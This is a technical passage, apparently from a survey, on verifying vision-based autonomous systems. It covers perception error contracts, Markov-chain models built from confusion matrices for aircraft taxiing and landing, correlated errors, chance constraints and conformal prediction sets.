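Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns pixel-level robustness rather than perception error. A network is robust if its output hardly changes when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This property compares outputs with each other and not with the truth, so a detector that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly robust. Small pixel changes are also a poor model of how camera images vary in practice. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel,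 and that a pixel-level bound wide enough to cover this would be too loose to prove anything. Safety is also hard to define in terms of pixels, as *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes, but a condition such as "one metre from the kerb" is easy to define in terms of states.

### A lane-keeping example

Let d be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the left, and let d̂ be the network's estimate of d. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimated distance, so the next deviation is d′ = d − 0.5d̂. Suppose the contract limits the error |d̂ − d| to 0.1 + 0.2|d|, which is 10 cm plus a fifth of the deviation. Since d′ = 0.5d − 0.5(d̂ − d),

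|d′| ≤ 0.5|d| + 0.5(0.1 + 0.2|d|) = 0.6|d| + 0.05.

Feedback again keeps the errors from accumulating. A deviation of at most 0.125 m stays within 0.125 m, because 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.125. For larger deviations, the bound shrinks towards this value. Starting from 1 m, it is 0.65 m after one step, 0.44 m after two and 0.13 m after ten.

Gentler steering does not lower the final bound. If the controller steers back by only a tenth of the estimate, the bound becomes |d′| ≤ 0.92|d| + 0.01, which also settles at 0.125 m, but more slowly. The worst case includes errors that point the same way at every step, as they might if the camera were mounted at a slight angle, and averaging cannot remove such a bias.

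An engineer can also work backwards from the requirement to the largest error that the control loop tolerates. Suppose the car must stay within 0.5 m of the centre. If its current deviation is d, it will be within that limit at the next step exactly when the estimate d̂ lies between 2d − 1 and 2d + 1. In the centre of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 m in either direction. At the left-hand limit, where d is 0.5, any estimate from 0 to 2 m keeps the car within the limit, so the network can overestimate the deviation by up to 1.5 m but underestimate it by only 0.5 m. These error limits depend only on the car and its controller, but the engineer needs images to check whether a particular network meets them.

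### Contracts built from data

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) combine the two directions in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. In their simulation, an electric car must stay within 2 m of the lane centre. It estimates its heading and its distance from the centre using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divide the car's possible states into cells. In each cell, they use linear regression on sample images to find the network's typical estimate for each true value, including any systematic bias. This typical estimate is the centre of the contract's set. They derive the radius from the safety requirement, using an optimizer to find the nearest estimate that would make the controller leave the required region and setting the radius just short of it. The program-analysis tool CBMC then checks the C code of the controller and the car's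 motion, with the contract in place of the network.

Because the radius doesn't depend on the network's errors, the proof would work equally well for a much worse network, although fewer of its estimates would fall inside the sets. For LaneNet and a similar robot that drives between rows of corn, the share inside exceeded 90% under some conditions but was much lower in some parts of the state space. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to their proof's strong requirement that a measure of the car's tracking error never increase from one step to the next. In the lane-keeping example, |d′| ≤ |d| holds only if d̂ lies between 0 and 4d. One centimetre left of the centre, the estimate would have to be between 0 and 4 cm. At the exact centre, the requirement would allow no error at all, even though a small error there is harmless.

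Contracts can also take other forms, such as the decision trees that Astorga and co-authors used in place of linear pieces (mentioned in Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*).

Li, Yang and colleagues take the radius from data and check whether it is small enough. They study a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Their algorithm begins with a wide range of lighting and fits sets that contain a chosen share of the estimates. If these sets would allow the aircraft to leave the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions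 in which the estimates are poor, and fits new sets. After 12 rounds it had a contract under which the aircraft provably stays inside the boxes.

Some of the conditions it removed were not obvious. When ambient light was close to normal, glare from the sun at certain angles kept the network from finding the runway points, but in dimmer light the sun at those angles helped. The removals seem justified, since eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions left the boxes.

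Under the remaining conditions, the sets contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true share is more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the measured share is at most δ. For 40,000 samples and a δ of 0.001, this margin is about 0.9 percentage points. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that were not used to fit the sets, but the algorithm uses the same samples to fit the sets and to measure the share. On fresh data from 30 further simulated landings, the share was higher, with 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates (98.6%) inside the sets.

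All 30 landings stayed in the boxes, but the theorem accounts for little of this success. About 410 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing, and the proof does not apply to a flight with even one such estimate. In one landing, the aircraft left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable. By the rule of three, 30 successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

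The contract was weaker in a second case, a racing drone in fog and poor light. Its sets contained 72.4% of the sampled estimates and 93.6% of the estimates along 20 simulated flights. All 20 flights stayed in the required corridor. Under conditions that the algorithm had excluded, 19 of 20 flights failed.

All of this work proves that its error bounds are sufficient for safety, but only tests whether the perception system's estimates conform to them. Proving conformance would require the missing equation for the camera, and Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in trying to prove anything mathematically about the sensor. They also warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as a probability of safety, because test samples spread evenly over states and conditions don't represent real driving. The method for the aircraft also leaves out some of the largest errors by design, because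 its fitting step aims to include only about 91% of the estimates.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract M gives the set M(s) of possible estimates for each true state s. A moving car has an estimate but doesn't know the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract. For an estimate y, the preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of all states s for which y lies in M(s). Their correction module discards any of these states that lie outside the safe region and picks the most dangerous of the rest. It then gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce in that state. For example, if the vehicle in front could be anywhere from 18 to 25 m away, the car brakes as it would for 18 m.

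Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays in its safe region if the network conforms to the contract. The proof also needs a ranking of states by risk, such that any action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky one. Braking suits such a ranking, since braking that is hard enough at 18 m is also hard enough at 25 m. Steering suits it less clearly. A car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge may be equally at risk, but steering right helps the first car and takes the second out of its lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their ranking by trial and error, so the theorem is better supported for the distance to the vehicle in front than for lane keeping.

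In practice, a Bayesian neural network learns the preimage directly from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, and produces a range of answers instead of a single one. The method was tested in CARLA on a car that follows another along a lane, with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, every scenario ended safely. With the real perception networks, only the nine in clear weather did. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the other 45 (73%), and in those 33 the drive took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

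In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the learned preimage, so the theorem did not apply. On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and another controller had none. The 73% does not describe ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the five kinds of bad weather for being extreme.

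### Other ways to obtain a bound

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) searches for the perception errors that matter, because sampling images at random is an inefficient way to find them. The researchers first design a controller assuming perfect perception, then use a program to search for simulated runs in which it fails. They fit upper and lower limits to the perception errors in those runs, design a new controller that tolerates such errors, and search again. For a lane-keeping task, 11 failed runs were enough. The camera's estimate of position was much less reliable than the measured heading. The final controller reacts about eight times as strongly to heading as the original did, and slightly less strongly to position.

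The procedure stops when the search finds no more failures in a fixed number of attempts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof. Their model also assumes that perception is perfect in any state far from the recorded failures, so the assurance covers only the errors that the search found.

Estornell and colleagues go further and bound the images themselves. They use standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which the picture consists of a few rigid parts on a fixed background. If the pole's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, geometry gives an upper and a lower limit for every pixel. The usual verification tools then carry these limits through the network and the equations of motion to produce a set that provably contains every state the simulated system can reach. The method worked for several time steps with colour images of 100 × 100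 pixels, although bounding the images for a single step took 26 seconds for a two-link arm. Unlike the other methods, this one needs no conformance test, but its proof applies only to a scene that somebody has divided into parts with known motions, which nobody can do for a busy street.

A learned image generator can represent more complicated scenes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* applies one to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The paper divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A previous verifier, using an older greyscale generator, left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, taking 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of these failures probably have little to do with perception, because by the paper's constants, even full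 braking from the first instant would not stop the car in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

With a new colour generator, the procedure used 550 hours of computing to find 4,677 cells safe and 3,498 with failures. Another 1,825 were undecided, almost all because the procedure had not yet reached them. These results are for a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's, with an average error in distance of 0.38 m rather than 0.17 m. In about ten hours, the procedure could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

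These proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the range of conditions that a proof covers is at least explicit. But the generator learned from simulated images, and the paper only measures how closely it reproduces them.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) fits a bound on perception error and uses it to plan. It compresses each image into a few numbers, predicts these numbers from the state with a linear formula, and fits a polynomial to the remaining error, so the bound varies with the state. The planner then chooses a path and a feedback controller together so that the robot stays safe for any error within the bound. The robot may therefore detour through places where its estimates are better. In a new environment, an engineer only has to refit the bound, not retrain the network.

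The proof assumes that perception error stays within the fitted bound, but the fitting method deliberately lets some data points exceed that bound, at a penalty. In 750 simulated runs of a car with an overhead camera, 12 (1.6%) violated a constraint, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed in those runs. A controller that planned as if perception were perfect violated constraints in 6.5% of runs. For a simulated quadrotor, neither method had any violations.

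### Perception that sharpens on approach

Controllers built from temporal logic often work with labels such as "stop sign" instead of distances, but their perception also tends to improve as the vehicle approaches an object. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (Kamale, Haesaert and Vasile, 2022) represents this improvement with a tree. The top level records whether a sign is present, and the levels below add its colour, its shape and finally its exact type. In the paper's example, the road ahead of the car consists of five cells. The car can detect a sign from five cells away, and can identify its colour from four, its shape from three and its exact type from two.

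The tree is then translated into environment assumptions in GR(1). One of them limits the shapes that the car may detect at the next step once it has detected a red sign. The resulting controller acts on partial information. As the car approaches a stop sign, it becomes attentive, slows down, prepares to stop, and then stops. In 100 simulated trials with a traffic light on a slippery road and a partly hidden yield sign, the controller consistently had more distance to react than one that waited for exact identification.

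The tree works like a perception contract for labels, because it lists the reports that are possible at each distance. Its assumptions are strict. Once the car detects a sign, it must still detect it at the next step. Another assumption in the stop-sign example is that if the car detects no sign at five cells, it will not detect one at four. A network that detects a sign late therefore violates an assumption, and Kamale and colleagues state that the controller then has no guarantee.

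### When the network misses a person

Worst-case bounds suit errors that have a size, but a failure to detect a person has none. The delivery vehicle's report p̂ is either true or false, and its proof of safety allows no misses. If the contract allowed misses, the vehicle could drive on with a person in front of it even when the contract was met, but no real network can be trusted to satisfy a contract that forbids misses. Numerical estimates have the same problem. If one distance estimate in 100,000 is wrong by 30 m, the worst-case bound must be at least 30 m, which is too wide to be useful to a vehicle in traffic.

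An engineer can allow misses where they do no harm. Ghosh and colleagues took this approach for a car that must brake for traffic cones. When the network fails to detect the cones, their model treats the estimated distance as infinite. In the model they fitted to 40 failed runs, this happens only when the cones are more than 35.2 m away. The final controller ignores any estimate above 16.5 m and slows to 7.6 m/s once it has detected the cones. A delivery vehicle that needs 3 m to stop could have a similar contract, which allows any report about people more than 5 m away but requires correct reports about anyone nearer. People nearby look larger in the image, so this contract is easier to satisfy than one that covers all distances, but a miss at 4 m still breaks it.

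Another option is to rely on the control loop to correct isolated errors. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a system may stay safe despite an occasional wrong output because physical systems change smoothly. A contract that covers several readings at once can make this precise. Suppose the lane-keeping network meets its usual error bound except for gross errors of up to 3 m in at most one of any three consecutive readings. A gross error gives |d′| ≤ 0.5|d| + 1.5, and each other reading gives |d′| ≤ 0.6|d| + 0.05 as before. A car that starts within 0.75 m of the centre then never strays more than 1.88 m from it. If every second reading may be a gross error, the limit rises to about 2.18 m, and if every reading may be, it is 3 m. Gentler steering made no difference to a constant bias, but it helps here because a controller that steers back by a tenth of the estimate instead of half lets a 3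 m error displace the car by only 0.3 m instead of 1.5 m.

For a missed person, the corresponding assumption would be that the network never misses the same person in, say, three consecutive images. This is much more doubtful, because whatever hides a person in one image, such as dark clothing, will probably hide them in the next.

The landing study excludes the conditions in which perception is poor. This works if gross errors have a cause that engineers can identify and the vehicle can recognise in time. Glare may be such a cause, but an unusual posture or costume probably isn't. Li, Yang and colleagues also note that their results hold only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. If gross errors remain possible under the accepted conditions, an engineer can use error rates instead of a bound. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of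 Vision-Based Autonomy* does this with a probabilistic model of perception built from sample runs.

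## Probabilistic models of perception error

A probabilistic model of perception gives, for each true state s, the probability q(ŝ | s) that the network reports the estimate ŝ. It replaces the camera and the network in the analysis, as a perception contract does, but it can also assign a probability to missing a person, so the proof doesn't have to rule such misses out. Engineers usually take the probabilities from a confusion matrix, the table of a classifier's errors on test data.

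### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The analysis divides distances into five bands and headings into three. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

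On 11,108 test images, the network put 70% of headings and 62% of distances in the right band. The errors in heading were very uneven:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages are the probabilities q(ŝ | s). The controller and the model of the aircraft's motion are deterministic, so each estimate leads to one action and each action to one next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum of q(ŝ | s) over all estimates ŝ that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′. These transition probabilities define a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can compute the chance that it reaches a failure within a given number of steps.

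The paper includes its PRISM code, so readers can follow the first steps by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight should continue straight. In the model it does so with probability 0.61, but it turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12 because the network has misestimated its position or heading. After a mistaken right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The controller then turns it back with probability 0.76, but turns it further right with probability 0.037. That second right turn takes the heading past 35 degrees, which counts as a failure. The chance of failure within two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

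The size of this model depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the size of the network or the complexity of the images. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. But the model includes only the information in the matrix, and for simplicity it treats errors in distance and heading as independent.

The percentages are estimates from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability of the whole loop. FACT could handle only four steps within a two-hour limit. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left produced the report "right", but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

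### Errors that matter to the controller

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every error equally, regardless of how it affects the controller. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a car approaching a group of pedestrians. If the car stops safely after detecting only one of them, counting the others as misses exaggerates the danger. Detectors also work better on nearby objects, and a matrix that pools all distances does not show this.

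*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), the later version of this work, offers two replacements. One is a separate matrix for each range of distances. The other replaces object classes with the propositions in the specification, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". With a standard detector and recorded street scenes, both led to less conservative estimates of the car's safety. However, splitting the data by distance leaves fewer images for each matrix, which widens the confidence intervals.

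Engineers often maximise a detector's recall, the share of real pedestrians that it detects, but this seemingly safe setting may not satisfy the specification. In the 2021 example by Badithela and colleagues, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the pavement and must not stop otherwise. No setting is best for both requirements, because higher recall generally comes with lower precision, the share of reported pedestrians who are real. The car becomes more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement.

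### Errors that persist

All of these models draw an independent perception error at each step. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network misses a person in one image out of ten, and the vehicle stops in time if it detects the person in at least one of three images. If the errors are independent, the vehicle fails with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If whatever hides the person in one image hides them in all three, the confusion matrix is the same, but the vehicle fails with probability 0.1.

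Most real cases lie in between. Let r be the probability that the network misses the person again after missing them in the previous image, and suppose that earlier images make no further difference. The probability of three misses in a row is then 0.1r², which is 0.025 if r is 0.5 and 0.064 if r is 0.8. An engineer can measure r on video, but not on unrelated photographs. The Markov chain can then include r through one extra variable that records whether the last image was a miss.

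Correlated errors can also make a system safer than the independent model predicts. In the example by Badithela and colleagues, the network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at top speed has to brake at every step to stop in time. It brakes for a pedestrian or an object, so it needs either label at each of the first nine steps and the correct label at the last. With independent errors, the probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) If the network gave the pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67. Assuming independence therefore underestimates safety when every image has to be usable, although it overestimates safety when one correct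 image is enough.

One probability in the taxiing study is optimistic because it treats repeated images as independent. The study adds a guard that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after a fixed number of failures. About 82% of images pass, and 76% of the headings estimated from these are correct, compared with 70% without the guard. With ten attempts, as in the published code, the modelled probability of giving up at any one step is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in a hundred million. But ten images taken in quick succession show almost the same scene. If low sun spoils the first, it will probably spoil the other nine, so the probability of giving up could be close to 18%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that such figures assume the test images are independent samples from a distribution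 that does not change over time.

One remedy is to find a cause of the persistence and put it in the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues built a separate matrix for each, and considered journeys made of two periods of 20 steps, each either bright or dark throughout. For comparison, they also modelled a journey in which the light changes at random at every step, in proportion to the images of each kind. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case probabilities of failure are:

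| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is about right as an average over journeys, but it is about ten times too high for an aircraft in steady bright light (0.030) and just over half the right figure for one in the dark (0.551). If both taxiing papers used the same images, their accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images are dark. Averaging 0.030 and 0.551 in that proportion gives about 0.33. The main problem with the independence assumption in this system is therefore that the pooled figure doesn't show when the aircraft is in danger, so an operator who knew only that figure would have no reason to avoid taxiing in the dark.

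For each period, Watson and colleagues compute the probability of failure from every starting state, and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. They can then chain periods together by multiplying matrices. They also prove a bound for unpredictable sequences of periods. Suppose some condition on the aircraft's likely position holds at the start, and each possible period preserves that condition, given no failure, and causes a failure with probability at most ε. Then any k periods, in any order, cause a failure with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright periods alone, ε can be 0.01, so the bound for ten periods is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the published ε is 0.306, and the bound for ten periods is 97%.

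Watson and colleagues' second example is a simulated racing car that senses the track by lidar, with separate models for straights, left turns and right turns. Under similarly good starting conditions, it fails with probability 0.069 on four right turns in a row and 0.338 on four left turns. They advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse.

The method requires someone to list the relevant conditions and collect data for each. Within a bright or dark period, it still draws errors independently. This assumption would fail, even in perfect light, if the network mistook a tyre mark for the centre line and the mark stayed in view for several seconds.

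### A guarantee that depends on fresh data

Error rates measured in one place may be wrong in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin, presents a three-step method for measuring how far a guarantee still applies in new conditions.

The algorithm first builds an interval MDP from data. It divides the possible states and estimates into tiles and counts how often each true tile leads to each estimated one. It turns these counts into exact confidence intervals, then works out which tiles the controller's actions can lead to. The number α is the permitted probability that the intervals fail to contain the true rates.

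In the second step, a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. If that probability is 1 − β, then with confidence 1 − α the real system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β under the conditions in which the data were collected.

The third step uses new data from the place where the system will run. For each tile, the algorithm starts with a uniform belief about the network's error rates and updates it with the new counts by Bayes' rule. It then draws many candidate sets of error rates from the updated belief, and the tile's score is the share that lies inside the old intervals. If the whole new system lies inside the intervals with probability 1 − γ, then with confidence 1 − γ it succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Here β bounds the probability that the system fails, and γ is the probability that the new system lies outside the intervals, where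 that bound may not hold.

In the main experiment, an agent starts in one corner of a square 12 units wide and must get within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in under 100 steps without hitting the far walls. It knows its own position exactly but receives noisy estimates of the target's position. The researchers used 576 tiles, each half a unit wide, with 200 estimates for each. With α = 0.05, the verified lower bound on the probability of success was 0.69 from the corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). In simulation, the agent almost always succeeded, so these bounds are conservative.

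Peper and colleagues then collected new data. Four data sets from unchanged conditions scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten data sets from conditions in which the estimates had a constant bias all scored 0.00, and the agent's success rate in those conditions ranged from 3% to 51%. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because even the smallest bias was 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target area. The researchers excluded smaller biases, for which an engineer would most need the score, because they could not say for certain whether such conditions should count as familiar.

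The scores also differ from the confidence 1 − γ in the theorem. The experiments take the median score over all tiles, while the paper states its theorem for the "most conservative method", which takes the lowest. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few tiles with little data can greatly lower the minimum. But the theorem requires all the tiles to conform, and half of them score no higher than the median. The algorithm updates its belief about each tile separately, so the probability that all of them conform is the product of their scores. With a hundred tiles and a median of 0.78, this product is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million. Even the minimum would overstate the theorem's confidence. A low product doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since a system can lie outside the intervals and still succeed. The median is better understood as a way to detect changed conditions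 than as the probability that the guarantee holds.

The first step has a similar gap, because the algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. The stated confidence of 95% therefore applies to each tile, not to all 576 together. The algorithm also checks where a tile leads by testing only its corners, and a neural controller may act differently in the middle. In both of the paper's case studies, the model still covered every trajectory the researchers simulated.

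The paper gives two bounds for half-unit tiles that still need reconciling. The main results give 0.69 from the corner, while a separate test of tile sizes, with the same α and the same property, gives 0.9998. The paper doesn't state a starting position for that test, and a different one might account for the gap. The paper also describes the training noise in two ways, once with a fixed variance of 0.5 and once with a variance between 0.5 and 4.0. The bound can also change sharply with a small change in tile width. In the tile-size test, it is 0.067 with tiles 0.8 units wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide.

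The second experiment uses a real vision network on a standard task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The verified probability of success is 0.9991, but the two starting points reported are close to the goal. In one of them, the car starts at its top speed and needs about four steps to reach the goal. The bound therefore doesn't cover the hard part of the task, which is building up momentum.

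This method also draws new randomness for the environment at every step. If a person in dark clothing stays hard to see, the probability of a miss following another miss may be 0.8, while the interval for the miss probability is, say, 0.07 to 0.14. The interval MDP then doesn't contain the real system, no matter how much data was used to build it.

### Planning with an uncertain estimate

The methods so far analyse a controller that treats each estimate as the truth. A controller can instead take the uncertainty into account. Sadigh and Kapoor introduced probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL) for this purpose in 2016. In PrSTL, the function μ in a basic statement μ(x) ≥ 0 may contain random quantities, such as the position of an obstacle, and the statement becomes

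P(μ(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes how safety formulas can include Bayesian models. A Bayesian classifier has a probability distribution over its parameters that narrows as the robot gathers data, so the same formula then lets the robot act less cautiously.

A condition of this form is called a chance constraint. If the error has a normal distribution, a chance constraint adds a safety margin. Suppose the delivery vehicle has to stay 2 m from a person, its distance estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and ε is 0.001. A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.001, so the estimated distance has to be at least 2 + 3.09 × 0.3, or 2.93 m. The tolerance ε applies to a single moment, so the permitted risk adds up over a run.

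A chance constraint limits how often the vehicle comes too close but not how close it comes. A controller that violates the 2 m limit by 10 cm in 1% of runs satisfies the same constraint as one that hits the person in 1% of runs. Risk measures such as conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases, distinguish the two. If loss is the distance by which the vehicle violates the limit, the average over the worst 1% of runs is 0.1 m for the first controller and 2 m for the second. Tumova and colleagues mention a version of STL by Safaoui and co-authors that builds formulas from such risk constraints.

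Planning over beliefs goes further, because the robot can choose actions that improve its knowledge. A belief is a probability distribution over the states the robot may be in. After an action u and a new estimate ŝ, the robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ q(ŝ | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, u) b(s),

where the sum runs over all previous states s. The planner then searches for actions that satisfy the specification with high enough probability, given how the belief may change.

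The light-dark problem, an example in the 2026 survey, shows why this matters. A robot has to reach a target in the dark, where it sees poorly, but there is a lit area elsewhere. A planner that assumes the robot is at its most likely position sends it straight to the target. A belief-space planner first sends it into the light to find out where it is, and then to the target.

Suppose the robot has to stop within 0.5 m of the target, and its position is uncertain with a standard deviation of 1 m. In the dark, a reading's error has a standard deviation of 2 m, so one reading reduces the uncertainty only to 0.89 m, and the robot has about a 42% chance of stopping close enough. In the light, the reading's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and one reading reduces the uncertainty to 0.1 m. Even if driving back to the target adds an error of 0.2 m, the robot then has a 97% chance of stopping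 close enough.

The robot could also stay in the dark and take more readings. Sixteen readings would reduce the uncertainty to 0.45 m if their errors were independent. If all the readings shared the same error, sixteen would be no more informative than one. The belief would still narrow, because the update assumes independent errors, and it would concentrate around a wrong position.

### Where the noise model comes from

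Chance constraints, risk measures and belief updates all need the correct distribution of errors, and their results are sensitive to rare, large errors. Suppose 99% of the delivery vehicle's distance estimates have errors that follow the assumed normal distribution, but the other 1% are several metres too long. With the 2.93 m margin, the real probability of coming too close is then about 1%, ten times the permitted value. Widening the margin slightly makes almost no difference, because the large errors exceed any practical margin.

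A neural network rarely comes with such a distribution. Many detectors give only a best estimate. Classifiers usually add a score between 0 and 1 for each class, but the score is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. Training raises the scores of correct answers on the training images, and a network can still give a high score to a wrong answer on an image unlike those.

Even a score that matches the frequencies in the training data estimates the probability of a person given the image, whereas the belief update needs the probability of the network's report given that a person is there. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how common people were in the training data. Suppose half of the training images showed a person, and a new image gets a score of 0.5. On a road where only one image in a hundred shows a person, the same evidence implies a probability of about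 1%. A planner that uses the score directly would brake when a person is very unlikely to be there.

A confusion matrix measures how often the network reports each state given the true state, averaged over the test images. More images of the same kind would make TaxiNet's averages more precise, but they would not show how long an error lasts or how the network performs at another airport.

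## Prediction sets with a stated chance of containing the truth

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to construct a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works for any predictor and any error distribution. For example, a perception component can report that a pedestrian is between 5.8 and 6.6 m away, rather than exactly 6.2 m, with a guarantee that such ranges contain the true distance at least 95% of the time. Vovk and co-authors set out the method in a 2005 book, and researchers in control and verification have since adopted it because it works with any neural network.

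### From past errors to a set

The engineer trains the network and then runs it on n further examples with known answers, the calibration data. Each example gets a score that measures how wrong the network was. For a distance estimate, the score can be the absolute error in metres. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m, the set for each new image is the network's estimate plus or minus 0.4 m.

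The guarantee assumes only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 0.95. In that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the truth.

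A poor network's sets are wider than a good network's but equally valid. The method also works for labels. A common score is one minus the number the classifier gives the true label, and the set contains every label whose number is above a threshold. The classifier's numbers need not be accurate probabilities, because the method uses only their order.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a useful set requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples, where α is the allowed probability that the set misses the truth. For α = 0.05 that is 19, and with fewer the only valid set is the one that contains every possible answer. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a lot of data to guarantee very low failure rates. For a failure probability of one in ten million, the minimum is about ten million examples, and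 with that minimum the set is as wide as the largest error among them.

### What the 95% is an average over

The 95% probability is an average over both the new example and the calibration data. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may by chance contain unusually small errors. For continuous scores, the survey gives the distribution of the actual coverage across calibration sets. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, coverage has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 40 gives coverage below 90%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

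An engineer can also ask for 99% confidence that the coverage of this particular set is at least 95%. One method in the survey raises the rank by an amount derived from Hoeffding's inequality, and it needs about 960 scores before the set is finite. An exact calculation needs only 90. If the set is as wide as the largest of n scores, its coverage is below 95% only if all n scores fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 90.

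The guarantee also averages over situations. If a tenth of encounters are at night, sets that always contain the truth by day but only half the time at night still have 95% coverage. According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. An engineer can calibrate separately for a few known conditions, such as the bright and dark taxiway images, but each condition needs its own calibration data.

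An average coverage guarantee can hide consistent failures for a rare group of people. Suppose the network fails to detect children on scooters, who appear in one encounter in a thousand. The chance that 99 calibration encounters include no such child is about 91%. The sets can then fail for every child on a scooter while coverage stays above 95%, because these failures account for only a fiftieth of the permitted 5%. If the vehicle moves to a street beside a school, where scooters are common, the new encounters are not exchangeable with the calibration encounters, so even the average guarantee no longer holds.

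### Covering a whole trajectory

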